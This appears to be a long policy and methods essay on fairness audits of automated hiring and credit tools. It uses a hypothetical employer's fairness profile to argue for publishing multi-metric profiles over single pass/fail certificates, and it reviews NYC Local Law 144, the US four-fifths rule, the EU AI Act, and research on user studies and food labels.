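New York City's Local Law 144 already requires some of this for automated hiring tools. A published audit has to compare selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, and give the number of people whose category is unknown. Auditors may leave out categories with less than 2% of the data, so readers need to know which ones are missing.

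Tomar hid labels only from the methods and kept the complete records for measuring the gaps. The experiment therefore doesn't show how wrong a published gap can be when the test file is incomplete. It also hasn't been tried on regulators or other readers of audits. For a single system, a tester can at least calculate how much the missing people could change each result.

### A completed profile

A hypothetical American employer uses a tool that shortlists job applicants. To test the tool, assessors interviewed all 6,000 applicants, including those it rejected, so the employer knows who was qualified. The employer recorded everyone's age, but 600 people didn't give their sex.

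| Group | Applicants | Qualified | Qualified and shortlisted | Unqualified and shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 50 | 2,250 | 900 | 738 | 270 |
| Men 50 and over | 750 | 300 | 222 | 90 |
| Women under 50 | 1,800 | 640 | 512 | 174 |
| Women 50 and over | 600 | 200 | 118 | 60 |
| Sex not recorded | 600 | 230 | 180 | 60 |

The employer and an outside auditor agreed on the readings, metrics and thresholds before the test:

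| Reading | Who holds it | Metric | Threshold and its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The employer's lawyers | Lowest shortlisting rate divided by the highest | At least 0.80, from US federal employment law |
| Equal opportunity | An association of older workers | Largest gap in the share of qualified people shortlisted | At most 0.10, set by the auditor |
| Predictive parity | Hiring managers | Largest gap in the share of shortlisted people who are qualified | At most 0.10, set by the auditor |

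They also agreed to test every reading by sex alone and again by sex and age together. The margin for the ratio uses 1 minus the ratio as the departure and 0.20 as the threshold.

| Reading | Groups covered | Result (95% interval) | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Sex | 0.82 (0.77 to 0.87) | 0.09 | undetermined |
| Demographic parity | Sex and age | 0.66 (0.58 to 0.76) | −0.69 | fail |
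| Equal opportunity | Sex | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.50 | pass |
| Equal opportunity | Sex and age | 0.23 (0.16 to 0.30) | −1.30 | fail |
| Predictive parity | Sex | 0.00 (−0.04 to 0.04) | 0.98 | pass |
| Predictive parity | Sex and age | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.17 | undetermined |

MetricFrame could calculate every result in this table, but people have to supply the readings, their holders and the thresholds. If the employer had tested only by sex, the profile would contain no failures. The tool shortlists 59% of qualified women aged 50 and over, compared with 82% of qualified men under 50. The largest of six gaps tends to be an overestimate, but both failures remain after correcting for six comparisons.

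Women aged 50 and over also have the lowest accuracy, at 76%, compared with 81% for all applicants whose sex is known. Men aged 50 and over are only slightly higher, at 78%, so a new sample could easily change which group has the lowest accuracy. The next-lowest group on equal opportunity is at 74%, so a new sample is much less likely to change the order on that measure.

The intervals exclude the 600 people whose sex is unknown. The tool shortlisted 40% of them, about the same as everyone else, but this doesn't show that they are typical in other ways. The employer can work out the two extremes for equal opportunity. If all the qualified people in this group whom the tool shortlisted were men and all those it rejected were women, men would be ahead by 0.12, which is a fail. In the opposite case, women would be ahead by 0.03. The same calculation for predictive parity gives gaps of 0.08 in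 either direction, within the threshold before allowing for sampling error. Such extremes are very unlikely, and treating them as the standard would leave most verdicts undetermined. It is more sensible to keep the pass on equal opportunity, state that it covers only applicants whose sex is recorded, and print the range next to it.

The last part of the profile lists what the employer did not test:

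- **Race and disability.** The employer has no records of either, so all three readings are undetermined for these groups.
- **Equalised odds.** The employer and the auditor rejected this reading because an interview does little harm to an unqualified applicant. Anyone who disagrees can use the counts above, which give false positive rates of 20% for men and 15% for women.
- **Similar treatment of similar applicants.** Nobody could agree on how to measure similarity between two applicants.

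## When to publish a profile instead of a single pass or fail

The employer's profile contains two passes, two failures and two undetermined verdicts. A conjunctive certificate would reduce all six to a single refusal, which is easier to read than a table. Whether the employer should publish the profile or the certificate depends on who will read it and what they have to decide.

### The case for a single verdict

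Many decisions have only two outcomes. A procurement officer either signs the contract or doesn't. If the testers publish only a profile, the officer still has to turn six verdicts into one. The officer usually knows less about the metrics than the testers do, and may not record the rule they used. Two officers with the same profile could decide differently. With a published rule, all vendors face the same standard and know in advance what they have to achieve.

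A verdict also makes the auditor responsible for a claim that may turn out to be wrong. Customers can hold an auditor to the signed statement "this system passes", but not if the auditor has published only accurate measurements and made no claim about whether the system is acceptable. Verdicts are also easier to enforce, because an inspector can fine a firm for using a tool that failed but can hardly fine it for a profile that looks bad.

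A profile also lets a firm advertise only its favourable results. The employer could truthfully announce that its tool shortlists qualified men and women at similar rates, and leave out the 23-point gap between qualified men under 50 and qualified women aged 50 and over. A regulator can prevent this by allowing firms to claim only that a system "passed", and only if it met the whole standard.

### The case for a profile

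A single verdict discards information that readers cannot recover. If a certifier applies the conjunctive rule to four readings and announces a fail, any of 15 of the 16 possible pass-or-fail patterns could have produced that verdict. Readers who have the profile can work out the verdict under this rule or any other.

The information lost in a single pass or fail matters most when readers judge a model by different standards. A bank's supervisor may want to know whether approved applicants repay, a court may ask about approval rates, and a rejected applicant may ask how often the model turns away creditworthy people in her group. All three questions are legitimate, and one model can do well on the first and badly on the others.

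Conflicts between readings are also conflicts of values. A certifier who passes a model despite the conflict between predictive parity and equalised odds has either favoured one side's idea of fairness or set thresholds loose enough to avoid the question. A formula that produces a single verdict makes this choice look technical, whereas a profile shows the conflict, so whoever settles it has to do so openly.

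Pass marks can also distort effort. A developer with a margin of −0.02 has a strong reason to make a small improvement, while one at 0.02 has none and one at −2 may give up. Publishing the margin makes every improvement visible.

A certifier can print the profile behind the certificate, and a regulator can forbid firms to quote a profile selectively. Certificates also invite misleading advertising, since a firm certified on one reading will be tempted to call its system "certified fair". The remaining disagreement is about who may turn the profile into a decision. If an accountable body has that power, it is better for that body to decide in public than to leave the decision to each reader. If no such body exists, a certificate lets a private certifier decide for people who never agreed to that.

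### What existing regimes require

| Regime | Who chooses the reading | Pass mark | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The city | None | Selection-rate ratios on the employer's website |
| US four-fifths rule | Federal agencies | A ratio of 0.80 | Usually nothing |
| EU AI Act | Not yet settled | None for bias | A mark of conformity for the whole system |
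| India's TEC standard | The assessor, for each use | Set by the assessor | A rating, if the developer publishes it |

New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires employers to publish audit results but sets no pass mark. DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144* explains that an employer that uses such a tool to hire or promote people must have it independently audited every year, publish the impact ratios and notify applicants. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing it, although someone suing for discrimination might use the figure. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits measure only this kind of bias, and only by race and gender, so what the law requires is closer to one row of a profile than to a full profile.

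Few employers have published audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one.

In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's own agency had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The agency struggled to spot violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post their audits, according to a Comptroller's summary reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local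 Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also lists inconsistent handling of complaints and inadequate reviews of the bias audits. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

These findings are good evidence against relying on firms to report themselves but weak evidence against profiles, because an employer that never disclosed its tool would have escaped a pass mark of 0.80 just as easily. *Auditing Work*, based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, attributes the problem to vague drafting. The law does not clearly define a covered tool or an independent auditor, so auditors, vendors and employers have worked out for themselves what it means in practice. A public register of tools would probably help more than a threshold. Still, the lack of a pass mark is a drawback, because even an employer that publishes a bad ratio has no duty under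 this law to improve it.

A publication requirement can also change what firms do before anyone enforces it. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided AI hiring tools. Applicants gain only if the process that replaces the tools is fairer, and the law does not require audits of human recruiters.

The four-fifths rule, or 80% rule, sets a threshold, but an employer whose ratio is below 0.80 can still show that its procedure is related to the job. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978.

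The rule's legal standing weakened during 2026. In June the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the US executive branch, concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. This is the executive branch's position, not a court ruling. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* describes what followed. The federal personnel office removed its references to the guidelines in July, and the Department of Labor's version lapsed on 26 October. On 16 October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), whose version applies to private employers, sent the White House a final rule for review that would withdraw the interpretive parts. The EEOC had planned to issue the rule in November, effective January 2027, but does not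 appear to have done so by early December, so its guidelines still stand.

Selection rates would still matter after withdrawal, because Title VII itself creates liability for unequal effects, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it, as National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes. A published ratio of 0.82 would keep its meaning, but a certificate that reads "meets the four-fifths rule" would lose its federal reference point. A separate EEOC plan could harm profiles more, because it would end the duty to keep data on selection by race, sex and ethnicity. Without such data, an employer's verdict can only be "undetermined".

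The EU AI Act relies on a single pass. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against all of the Act's requirements. Providers of hiring tools do this check themselves, then sign a declaration and add the CE mark. According to National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for employment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Most hiring tools will probably count as high-risk. A compliance specialist in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* warns that a system in the listed areas always counts as high-risk if it profiles people.

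Since the Act does not specify how to measure bias, the details may come from prEN 18283, a draft European standard on managing bias. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards body, lists a version from November 2026. The final standard could have legal effect, because products that meet a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal are presumed to conform to the corresponding law, according to CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

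The scope of this draft has shifted. In February, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, described a standard for bias that the provider or deployer does not intend, in line with their own specifications. A vendor that had specified only equal opportunity might have argued that unequal selection rates fell outside such a standard. The November scope "includes" bias unwanted under those specifications, which leaves room for other kinds. It still gives prominence to the firm's own specification, and a vendor's specification is a poor source for a reading that applicants are supposed to accept. An earlier technical report from ISO/IEC (2023) has separate entries for equalised odds, equal opportunity, demographic parity and equal false positive rates, so the drafters have had several readings available to them.

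*Standardised bias?* also raises doubts about whether it is legitimate to leave such questions to standards bodies. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards organisations, decided to skip the formal vote on AI standards once a draft has had a positive public enquiry, and to leave any comments for the next version. If the bias standard takes this route, objections to its readings may not affect the first edition. A public enquiry can still stop a draft. The standard on quality management failed its first enquiry, which drew 1,288 comments, and appeared later in 2026. In late November the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

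The same Act requires something closer to a profile from some deployers. Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must assess the effects on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a questionnaire for these assessments. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a method to researchers who apply for EU funding, though it is not official guidance. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the method rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. The rating reflects the likelihood and severity of the harm, the number of people exposed and the difficulty of putting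 the harm right. The method gives no overall number, so a very high risk to one right remains visible even when the risks to others are low.

According to OpenGov Asia, India's TEC standard gives both a score for each fairness metric and a combined score. Buyers should ask for the separate scores, because the combined one can hide a failure.

### A test for choosing the format

These regimes differ mostly in how much an authority has settled, which suggests four questions, in this order:

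1. **Do the verdicts agree?** If the system passes every admissible reading, or fails every one, publish that result and name the readings. Otherwise continue.
2. **Has a competent authority fixed one reading for this decision?** If not, issue no overall pass or fail, and go to question 4.
3. **Is the threshold settled?** If it is, issue a verdict on the reading that the authority chose. If not, publish the measured value and its interval without a verdict.
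4. **Can the user act on the differences between readings?** If so, give that user the full profile. If not, lead with a short result and make the profile available behind it.

The second question is the hardest. A competent authority is someone entitled to choose a reading for the people the decision affects. Legislatures and regulators qualify within their jurisdictions. A buyer and a vendor can choose for their own contract but cannot decide for applicants what fairness means. Authority can also be disputed, as it now is with the American guidelines, so the report should name the authority and give a date.

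An authority may also choose a poor reading. If a regulator defines demographic parity by sex alone, a pass can be correct under that definition without showing whether older women are treated equally. Testers should therefore publish the verdicts under the other readings beside the official one, so that people can use them to challenge the regulator's choice.

On the third question, a threshold is not settled if the firm can choose it. *Users’ Needs in Interactive Bias Auditing Tools* (Lenders and Calders, 2023) lists when an audit passes or fails as one of the field's open questions. It describes the web version of Aequitas, in which the user enters a tolerated disparity and the tool marks each metric as passed or failed. A firm could keep adjusting that number until the failures disappeared. Even a settled threshold gives no definite verdict if the confidence interval contains it.

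Firms should not decide alone whether anyone can use the details, because they benefit from deciding that nobody can. Buyers can use the details to choose another product, developers to change the model, and regulators to investigate. A rejected applicant can rarely change the tool, but she may be able to challenge the decision, and for that she needs the result for her own group.

### Between a certificate and a profile

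A certificate can state which readings of a value it covers. Know-Center, an Austrian research centre, argues in a white paper that certification makes sense only if the public result is "this application is fair in the following sense", followed by a plain description of the definition. Under its proposal, the developer would define fairness for the application, and the certifier would review that definition, check for harms it leaves out, measure the system and write the report. Developers would also ask how fair the situation is without the system, a question most certificates leave out.

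If the developer chooses the definition of fairness and the certifier only checks whether it makes sense, the developer can choose a sensible definition that its system already meets. A certificate of this kind should therefore also name the admissible readings that the system failed. For the first invented lender, it might read: "Passes equal opportunity and predictive parity; fails demographic parity and equalised odds; all gaps measured against a limit of 0.10." This is only slightly longer than "certified fair", although a firm may still reduce it to a logo on its website unless the logo's licence forbids that.

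A second form combines a required minimum with a profile. A regulator sets a threshold on one reading that every system must meet, and requires each firm to publish its results on the other readings. Inspectors can then enforce the minimum, while the profile shows how the system does on the readings the minimum doesn't cover. Conflicts between readings cannot make the requirement impossible to meet while only one reading is compulsory. They can once the regulator adds others, so each time it adds one, it needs to check that a useful system can meet the whole set. The regulator also has to keep people from looking only at the minimum, for instance by requiring firms to print the worst margin next to the pass.

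The third form is the three-way result that follows from supervaluationism: passes all, fails all, or mixed. It is short and does not rank the readings. If there is at least one secure pass and one secure fail, the result is mixed whatever the remaining verdicts are. Otherwise, any undetermined verdict leaves the overall result undetermined.

The drawback of three-way results is that "mixed" may be the usual answer. All seven models in *Fair Enough* would have been mixed. Its list includes metrics that nearly every model passes and one that every model fails, so this result was almost certain in advance. Three-way results need a short list of readings that people actually defend, and a "mixed" result needs the profile attached.

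### One hiring tool in New York and Germany

Suppose the vendor of the shortlisting tool in the completed profile sells it to private employers in New York City and Germany, and the same test results apply in both places.

| Question | New York City | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Do the verdicts agree? | No | No |
| Has an authority fixed a reading? | Yes, the ratio of selection rates | No |
| Is the threshold settled? | The city has none; the federal guidelines use 0.80 for now | Does not arise |
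| Can the user act on the differences? | Yes | Yes |

In New York, the employer publishes the ratio of women's to men's selection rates, 0.82, without a verdict. The auditor would also need data on race and ethnicity, which the employer in the example does not have. Under the federal guidelines, the employer can report that 0.82 is above 0.80, but it should add that the verdict is undetermined because the interval includes 0.80.

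Neither regime would reveal the tool's worst results. Local Law 144 does not cover age, and the federal guidelines apply the ratio to sex, race and ethnicity, so the ratio of 0.66 between groups defined by sex and age fails only the threshold that this employer and its auditor chose to adopt. An employer that published only what the city requires would report a ratio of 0.82 and nothing about qualified women aged 50 and over. The vendor should supply the full profile because the employer can act on the results for these women, for example by having a person review the applications that the tool rejects.

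In Germany, the vendor will need the CE mark from 2 December 2027. The mark will show that the vendor has declared conformity with the Act, but buyers should not treat it as a verdict on any particular reading of fairness. European equality law covers both sex and age in employment, but it does not specify a fairness metric either. Know-Center quotes legal scholars who see a clear gap between statistical measures of fairness and the context-sensitive evidence the European Court of Justice uses. No authority has chosen a reading, so the overall result is "mixed". The employer and the supervising authority should get the whole profile, and applicants should get a short statement with a link to it. A private employer does not have to carry out the Act's rights assessment for a hiring tool, but a city council that bought the same tool would.

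Data may also become easier to obtain in Europe, while American employers may lose the duty to collect them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendment extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain kinds of bias, so the German employer may be able to test some of the groups that the profile lists as undetermined.

A German buyer can write a minimum requirement into the contract without waiting for the bias standard. For example, the contract could require that the share of qualified people shortlisted differ by at most 0.10 across all groups defined by sex and age. This fixes one reading and one threshold for that purchase, and the tool fails, as it did on the same test in the employer's profile.

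## What decision-makers can do with a profile

The German buyer who writes one reading into a contract could not base that decision on a pass or fail alone. Regulators, developers and rejected applicants can also use the shortlisting tool's profile, but each needs a different part of it.

### One profile, several decisions

A regulator can approve the tool for some applicants and not for others. Suppose it has made equal opportunity the governing reading, which decides whether employers may use a tool. Among applicants under 50, the tool shortlists 82% of qualified men and 80% of qualified women. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −2 to 6 percentage points, a secure pass at a threshold of 10. The regulator could let the tool reject applicants under 50 without human review and require a person to review every applicant aged 50 or over whom it rejects, if the law allows employers to treat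 the age groups differently. Among the tested applicants whose sex is known, this would mean reviewing 860 people, 160 of them qualified. With only a pass or fail verdict, the regulator would have either blocked the tool for everyone or approved it without a review for older women.

A developer can use the profile to decide what to repair. The tool fails the 80% rule because it shortlists too few women aged 50 and over, and shortlisting 38 more of them would be enough to pass. But it matters which 38:

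| Repair | Demographic parity (ratio) | Equal opportunity (gap) | Predictive parity (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Add 38 rejected older women at random | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Add 38 qualified older women | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Only about seven of 38 women picked at random would be qualified, so this repair leaves one failure in place and creates another. A developer who knew only that the tool had failed the 80% rule might well choose it, because it is much easier than the other repair. The last row is a best case, since no real model can select exactly the qualified people, but it shows that the developer should work on recognising qualified older women, not just on selecting more older women.

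A rejected applicant can use the result for her own group. The tool rejects 41% of qualified women aged 50 and over, which gives a rejected woman in that group good reason to ask for a person to review her application. This rate does not prove that the tool was wrong about her. Of the 422 rejected women in her group, 82 were qualified, or about one in five, so she still needs evidence of her own qualifications.

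### Comparing three systems

Suppose a buyer is choosing between shortlisting tools from three vendors and tests them on the same applicants, with a threshold of 0.10 for every reading. The table gives each gap, with the margin in brackets.

| | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.04 (0.6) | 0.08 (0.2) | 0.12 (−0.2) |
| Birch | 0.13 (−0.3) | 0.03 (0.7) | 0.05 (0.5) |
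| Cedar | 0.14 (−0.4) | 0.06 (0.4) | 0.05 (0.5) |

All three tools fail under the conjunctive rule and pass under the majority rule, so neither certificate would help the buyer choose. But Birch beats Cedar on two readings and equals it on the third, which economists call dominance. The buyer can remove Cedar without choosing weights or putting the margins on a common scale, because this step doesn't trade one reading against another.

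Whether Birch dominates Cedar depends on what the table includes. Cedar might be cheaper or more accurate, or do better on a reading that nobody tested. The error rates for each group also matter. Birch's one-point lead on demographic parity may be chance, so the buyer should check the confidence interval for the difference.

Alder and Birch remain, and more data are unlikely to settle the choice between them. Alder is better on demographic parity and Birch on the other two readings. Alder scores higher under the worst-case rule (−0.2 against −0.3), but Birch scores higher under equal weights (0.3 against 0.2). The buyer has to state a priority, which leads to Alder if demographic parity comes first and Birch if either of the other readings does.

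A buyer who prefers weights can work out the weight at which the choice changes. If demographic parity gets more than 40% of the weight, and equal opportunity and predictive parity split the rest equally, Alder wins. People who disagree about the exact weight then only need to agree whether it is above or below 40%.

### What people without AI training chose

Experts usually set such priorities, although other people are affected by the results. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) gave the task to people with no training in AI. Each participant spent nearly two hours with a researcher and a prototype tool, assessing a model that rated applicants in the German Credit data as good or bad risks. Participants chose the features (such as age or gender) on which the model should treat people fairly, ranked them, and picked a metric and a threshold for each. The analysis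 covers 26 of the 30 people recruited. The other four thought fairness depended on which information the model should use, not on its results.

The 26 participants cared about far more than the characteristics that discrimination law protects. They chose about six features each, and together they chose 19 of the 20 available. The most common choices were gender and foreign-worker status, with 21 people each, and age, with 20. Eight participants put a feature other than these three first. Fifteen chose whether the applicant had a telephone, which one of them called "just nonsense" as a basis for a credit rating.

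Together they made 128 pairs of a feature and a metric:

| Metric | What it requires | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | The same result for a person if only the feature, such as age, were different | 31 |
| Custom | The participant's own definition | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | Equal true positive rates | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | Equal approval rates among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as the amount they want to borrow | 18 |
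| Consistency | The same result for similar people | 18 |
| Equalised odds | Equal true and false positive rates | 10 |
| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates | 0 |

Twenty people used different metrics for different features. The custom definitions mostly combined existing metrics. Some participants wanted both equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness, so that the model would treat creditworthy people alike as a group and also ignore irrelevant facts about each person. Luo and colleagues point out that a developer could combine the two by requiring both, weighting them, or giving one priority. The participants' combinations therefore also needed an aggregation rule, and few of them could have known how much the verdict depends on which rule is used.

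For the most common pairs, the average tolerated departure was between 3.2% and 6%, which is stricter than the 10% or 20% that experts usually allow. Thresholds for custom definitions ranged from 0.5% to 40%.

A study like this can show that a view exists and what reasons people give for it. It also shows that people without training can do the task, and that a list of readings drawn up by experts may leave out some that the public cares about. It can't show how common any of these views are, because participants were recruited through social media and university channels, and most were under 30. Each average threshold is based on three to six people.

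I would rely least on the finding that participants were strict, because they gave up nothing by choosing a low threshold, and some relaxed theirs after considering what was feasible. A low threshold would also be hard to enforce, because the test file had 200 people, as the first lender's did, and that lender's gaps were uncertain by 14 points or more in each direction.

### Recording the choice

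Suppose the buyer gives priority to equal opportunity and chooses Birch. It should record the decision in enough detail for people who disagree to check it:

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Decision | Buy Birch, version 1, to shortlist applicants for office jobs |
| Decided by | Head of recruitment, with the date |
| Alternatives | Alder; Cedar, removed because Birch equals or beats it on every reading |
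| Governing reading | Equal opportunity, with a gap of at most 0.10 |
| Reason | No later stage of hiring corrects the rejection of a qualified applicant |
| Reading overridden | Demographic parity, with a gap of 0.13 against a limit of 0.10 |
| Objections | The company's lawyers preferred Alder because of this gap |
| What would change the decision | A weight above 40% on demographic parity |
| Next review | After any update to the model, or in 12 months |

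The entry for the overridden reading is the easiest to leave out, but it is the most useful to a critic, who can attack the stated reason for the override, for example by showing that a later stage of hiring does correct wrongful rejections. Without this entry, the record shows only that equal opportunity was met. A buyer can override only optional readings, so the record should also confirm that the law does not require the overridden one.

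The buyer can explain the readings with invented examples, then ask for the ranking, and only then show the results. Ten of the 26 people in the credit study changed their priorities after working with the metrics, so a ranking made before anyone has explained the readings may not last. Waiting until the results are known makes fairness hacking easier.

When several parties have to agree, *EARN Fairness* (2024) offers a procedure. An interactive tool explains the metrics, people identify the ones they prefer, and the group negotiates a shared choice. Luo and colleagues warn that these negotiations can end in deadlock and are hard to run with many people.

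### After a model update

An update can undo the reason for a choice without changing the certificate for the worse. Suppose Birch's vendor releases version 2:

| Reading | Gap, version 1 | Gap, version 2 | Change in margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.13 | 0.09 | +0.4 | fail, now pass |
| Equal opportunity | 0.03 | 0.07 | −0.4 | pass, still pass |
| Predictive parity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | pass, still pass |

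Birch has gone from failing to passing under the conjunctive rule, and its score with equal weights is still 0.3. But it has become worse on the reading the company bought it for, and its lead over Alder on equal opportunity has shrunk from five points to one. Alder still has the smaller gap on demographic parity, so the company should reopen the decision.

This comparison works only if nothing but the model has changed. The testers should run both versions on the same applicants, with the same groups, metrics, thresholds and toolkit version, and report an interval for each change. If they need newer test data, they should run the old version on those data too. Otherwise they can't tell a change in the model from a change in the applicants. The contract should therefore keep the old version available until the test is finished.

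Many published documents lack the information needed for even the first step. Developers often describe a model in a short document called a model card. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that the model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, lacked essential categories for recording versions.

### Experiments on AI reports

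All of this assumes that people can use a profile. Experiments on AI reports have mostly varied the reports' length, layout or wording, and offer only indirect evidence on whether people make better decisions with several indicators than with one.

In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public wrote emails for or against a supermarket's AI system. Each person wrote one email using a short card and another, about a different system, using a long report. Two of the researchers scored the emails without knowing which document the writer had used. Emails written with the card averaged 3.33 out of 5, compared with 2.12 for the report, a difference of roughly one standard deviation. People also finished faster with the card. The card kept separate entries for data, models, benefits and risks, so this is evidence for a short profile, not for a merged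 score. The researchers gave higher scores to specific and varied arguments, and the task had no correct decision.

Extra explanation can do harm by increasing trust in a discriminatory model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), about 80 people saw such a model with different amounts of explanation. Average trust was 16.8 with the least explanation and 25.3 with the most, and people were most likely to call the model fair in the two conditions with the most explanation. Only three participants showed even a partial understanding of what drove its predictions.

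A label can influence people more than the numbers next to it. In *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023) had people choose between an investment model with equal returns for men and women and one with higher but unequal returns. People were less likely to choose a model labelled as biased, even if it was the fairer of the two. The effect of format was less consistent. In the first experiment, with 1,326 people, 49.8% chose the fairer model when they read the returns as text and 34.8% when they saw bar charts. In the second, which tested more versions of each format on 410 people, the share was slightly higher with bar charts (42.7%) than with text (41.0%).

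People may also ignore what a number measures. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) gave users scores for the quality of an AI system's explanations and sometimes swapped the names of the scores. Users responded to the numbers regardless of their names. If readers treat fairness metrics the same way, a profile needs to state each result in words.

Additional relevant information can change people's judgement for good reason. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), people rated three options for how a model might treat two racial groups. When they learned that the groups' results differed by 10%, they rated the option that matched this difference highest on average. When the groups' results were equal, they rated that option below the other two. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a benefit from explaining unfairness to people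 who made simulated parole decisions, but the explanations covered only one kind of unfairness, discrimination in denying parole.

### What food labels add

Research on food labels is more relevant to the question because it has directly compared summaries with separate ratings. Nutri-Score, a French label, grades a food from A to E. It works like the weighted rule, because fibre, protein and fruit can compensate for sugar, salt, saturated fat and calories. The British traffic-light label rates the main nutrients separately, like a profile.

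The largest of three trials that measured purchases in shops or online stores took place in 60 French supermarkets. Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues put 1.9 million labels on products and analysed about 1.7 million purchases (*Effects of Front-of-Pack Labels on the Nutritional Quality of Supermarket Food Purchases*). Grummon, O'Sullivan and colleagues randomly assigned shoppers in a simulated online store to different labels (*Nutrition Info and Other Front-of-Package Labels and Simulated Food and Beverage Purchases*, 2025). Finkelstein, Ang and colleagues had people in Singapore shop with each label in turn, with up to a one-in-three chance of having to buy what they chose (*A Randomized Controlled Trial Evaluating the Relative Effectiveness*, 2019).

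| Trial | Comparison | Summary label | Separate ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, 60 supermarkets | No front label | Nutri-Score: 14% more purchases of the healthiest third of products; SENS: no benefit | Traffic lights: 8% more; Nutri-Repère: no benefit |
| Grummon and colleagues, 5,636 people | Labels on healthier foods only | 2.42 points healthier out of 100 | No difference (−0.04) |
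| Finkelstein and colleagues, 147 people | No front label | 1.09 points healthier out of 90 | 1.16 points healthier |

Summaries did better in two of the trials, but the reason is uncertain. The American labels also differed in their colours and in how they scored foods. In France, the other summary label, SENS, had essentially no benefit, so merging the information isn't enough by itself. The French effects were on average 17 times smaller than those in comparable laboratory studies. The AI experiments may also overstate real-world effects, because none of them followed people making real purchases or decisions at work.

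Summaries have a clearer advantage in helping people rank products. *Objective understanding of the Nutri-score front-of-pack label by European consumers* tested labels with 12,391 people in 12 European countries. The odds of improving at ranking foods correctly were 3.23 times as high with Nutri-Score, and 1.68 times as high with traffic lights, as with a label that lists nutrient amounts. *Consumers' food choices, understanding and perceptions*, a Belgian experiment, also found Nutri-Score best for ranking but found no significant differences in what people chose.

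The Singapore trial is the most useful for a fair comparison because it measured several outcomes. Nutri-Score raised the average Nutri-Score of people's shopping, while the traffic lights barely changed it. But the traffic lights cut calories by about 20 per serving and reduced the sugar in the drinks people bought, and Nutri-Score had no statistically significant effect on either. The summary label helped people improve the overall score it was designed around, while the separate ratings helped with particular nutrients.

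Researchers can test measures of overall diet quality against later disease, but they have no comparable test for overall fairness. A summary would let people judge fairness faster, but with weights that many of them reject. Even where an authority has decided which reading governs, people who hold other readings still need the separate results, just as someone limiting sugar needs the sugar content as well as an overall nutrition score.

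### Overload, selective reading and shifted responsibility

Nine of the 26 participants in the credit study said that understanding the metrics took a lot of time and effort, and three complained of too much information. They had a researcher beside them, which few buyers will have. A profile still needs some detail, since people interviewed about AI labels in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) welcomed simplicity but missed the detail.

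*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes showing a plain-language summary first, with a detailed version for those who want it. Every test comes with notes on what it measures, its main caveat and its intended use. For the shortlisting tool, the summary could read: "The tool fails equal opportunity for women aged 50 and over because it shortlists 59% of those who are qualified, compared with 82% of qualified men under 50. It passes when the comparison covers men and women of all ages. Two of six verdicts are undetermined." Explanations that don't help readers understand a verdict should go in the detailed version or be left out.

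Selective reading often begins with the publisher. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed about 32,000 model cards and found that only 17.4% had a section on limitations. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites interviews with developers who were selective about which ethical issues they documented. Fixing the list of readings before the test prevents omissions, and sorting the results from the worst margin to the best makes failures hard to miss. The summary should name the reading and the group that failed instead of calling the tool "biased", because a general label can draw attention away from the numbers.

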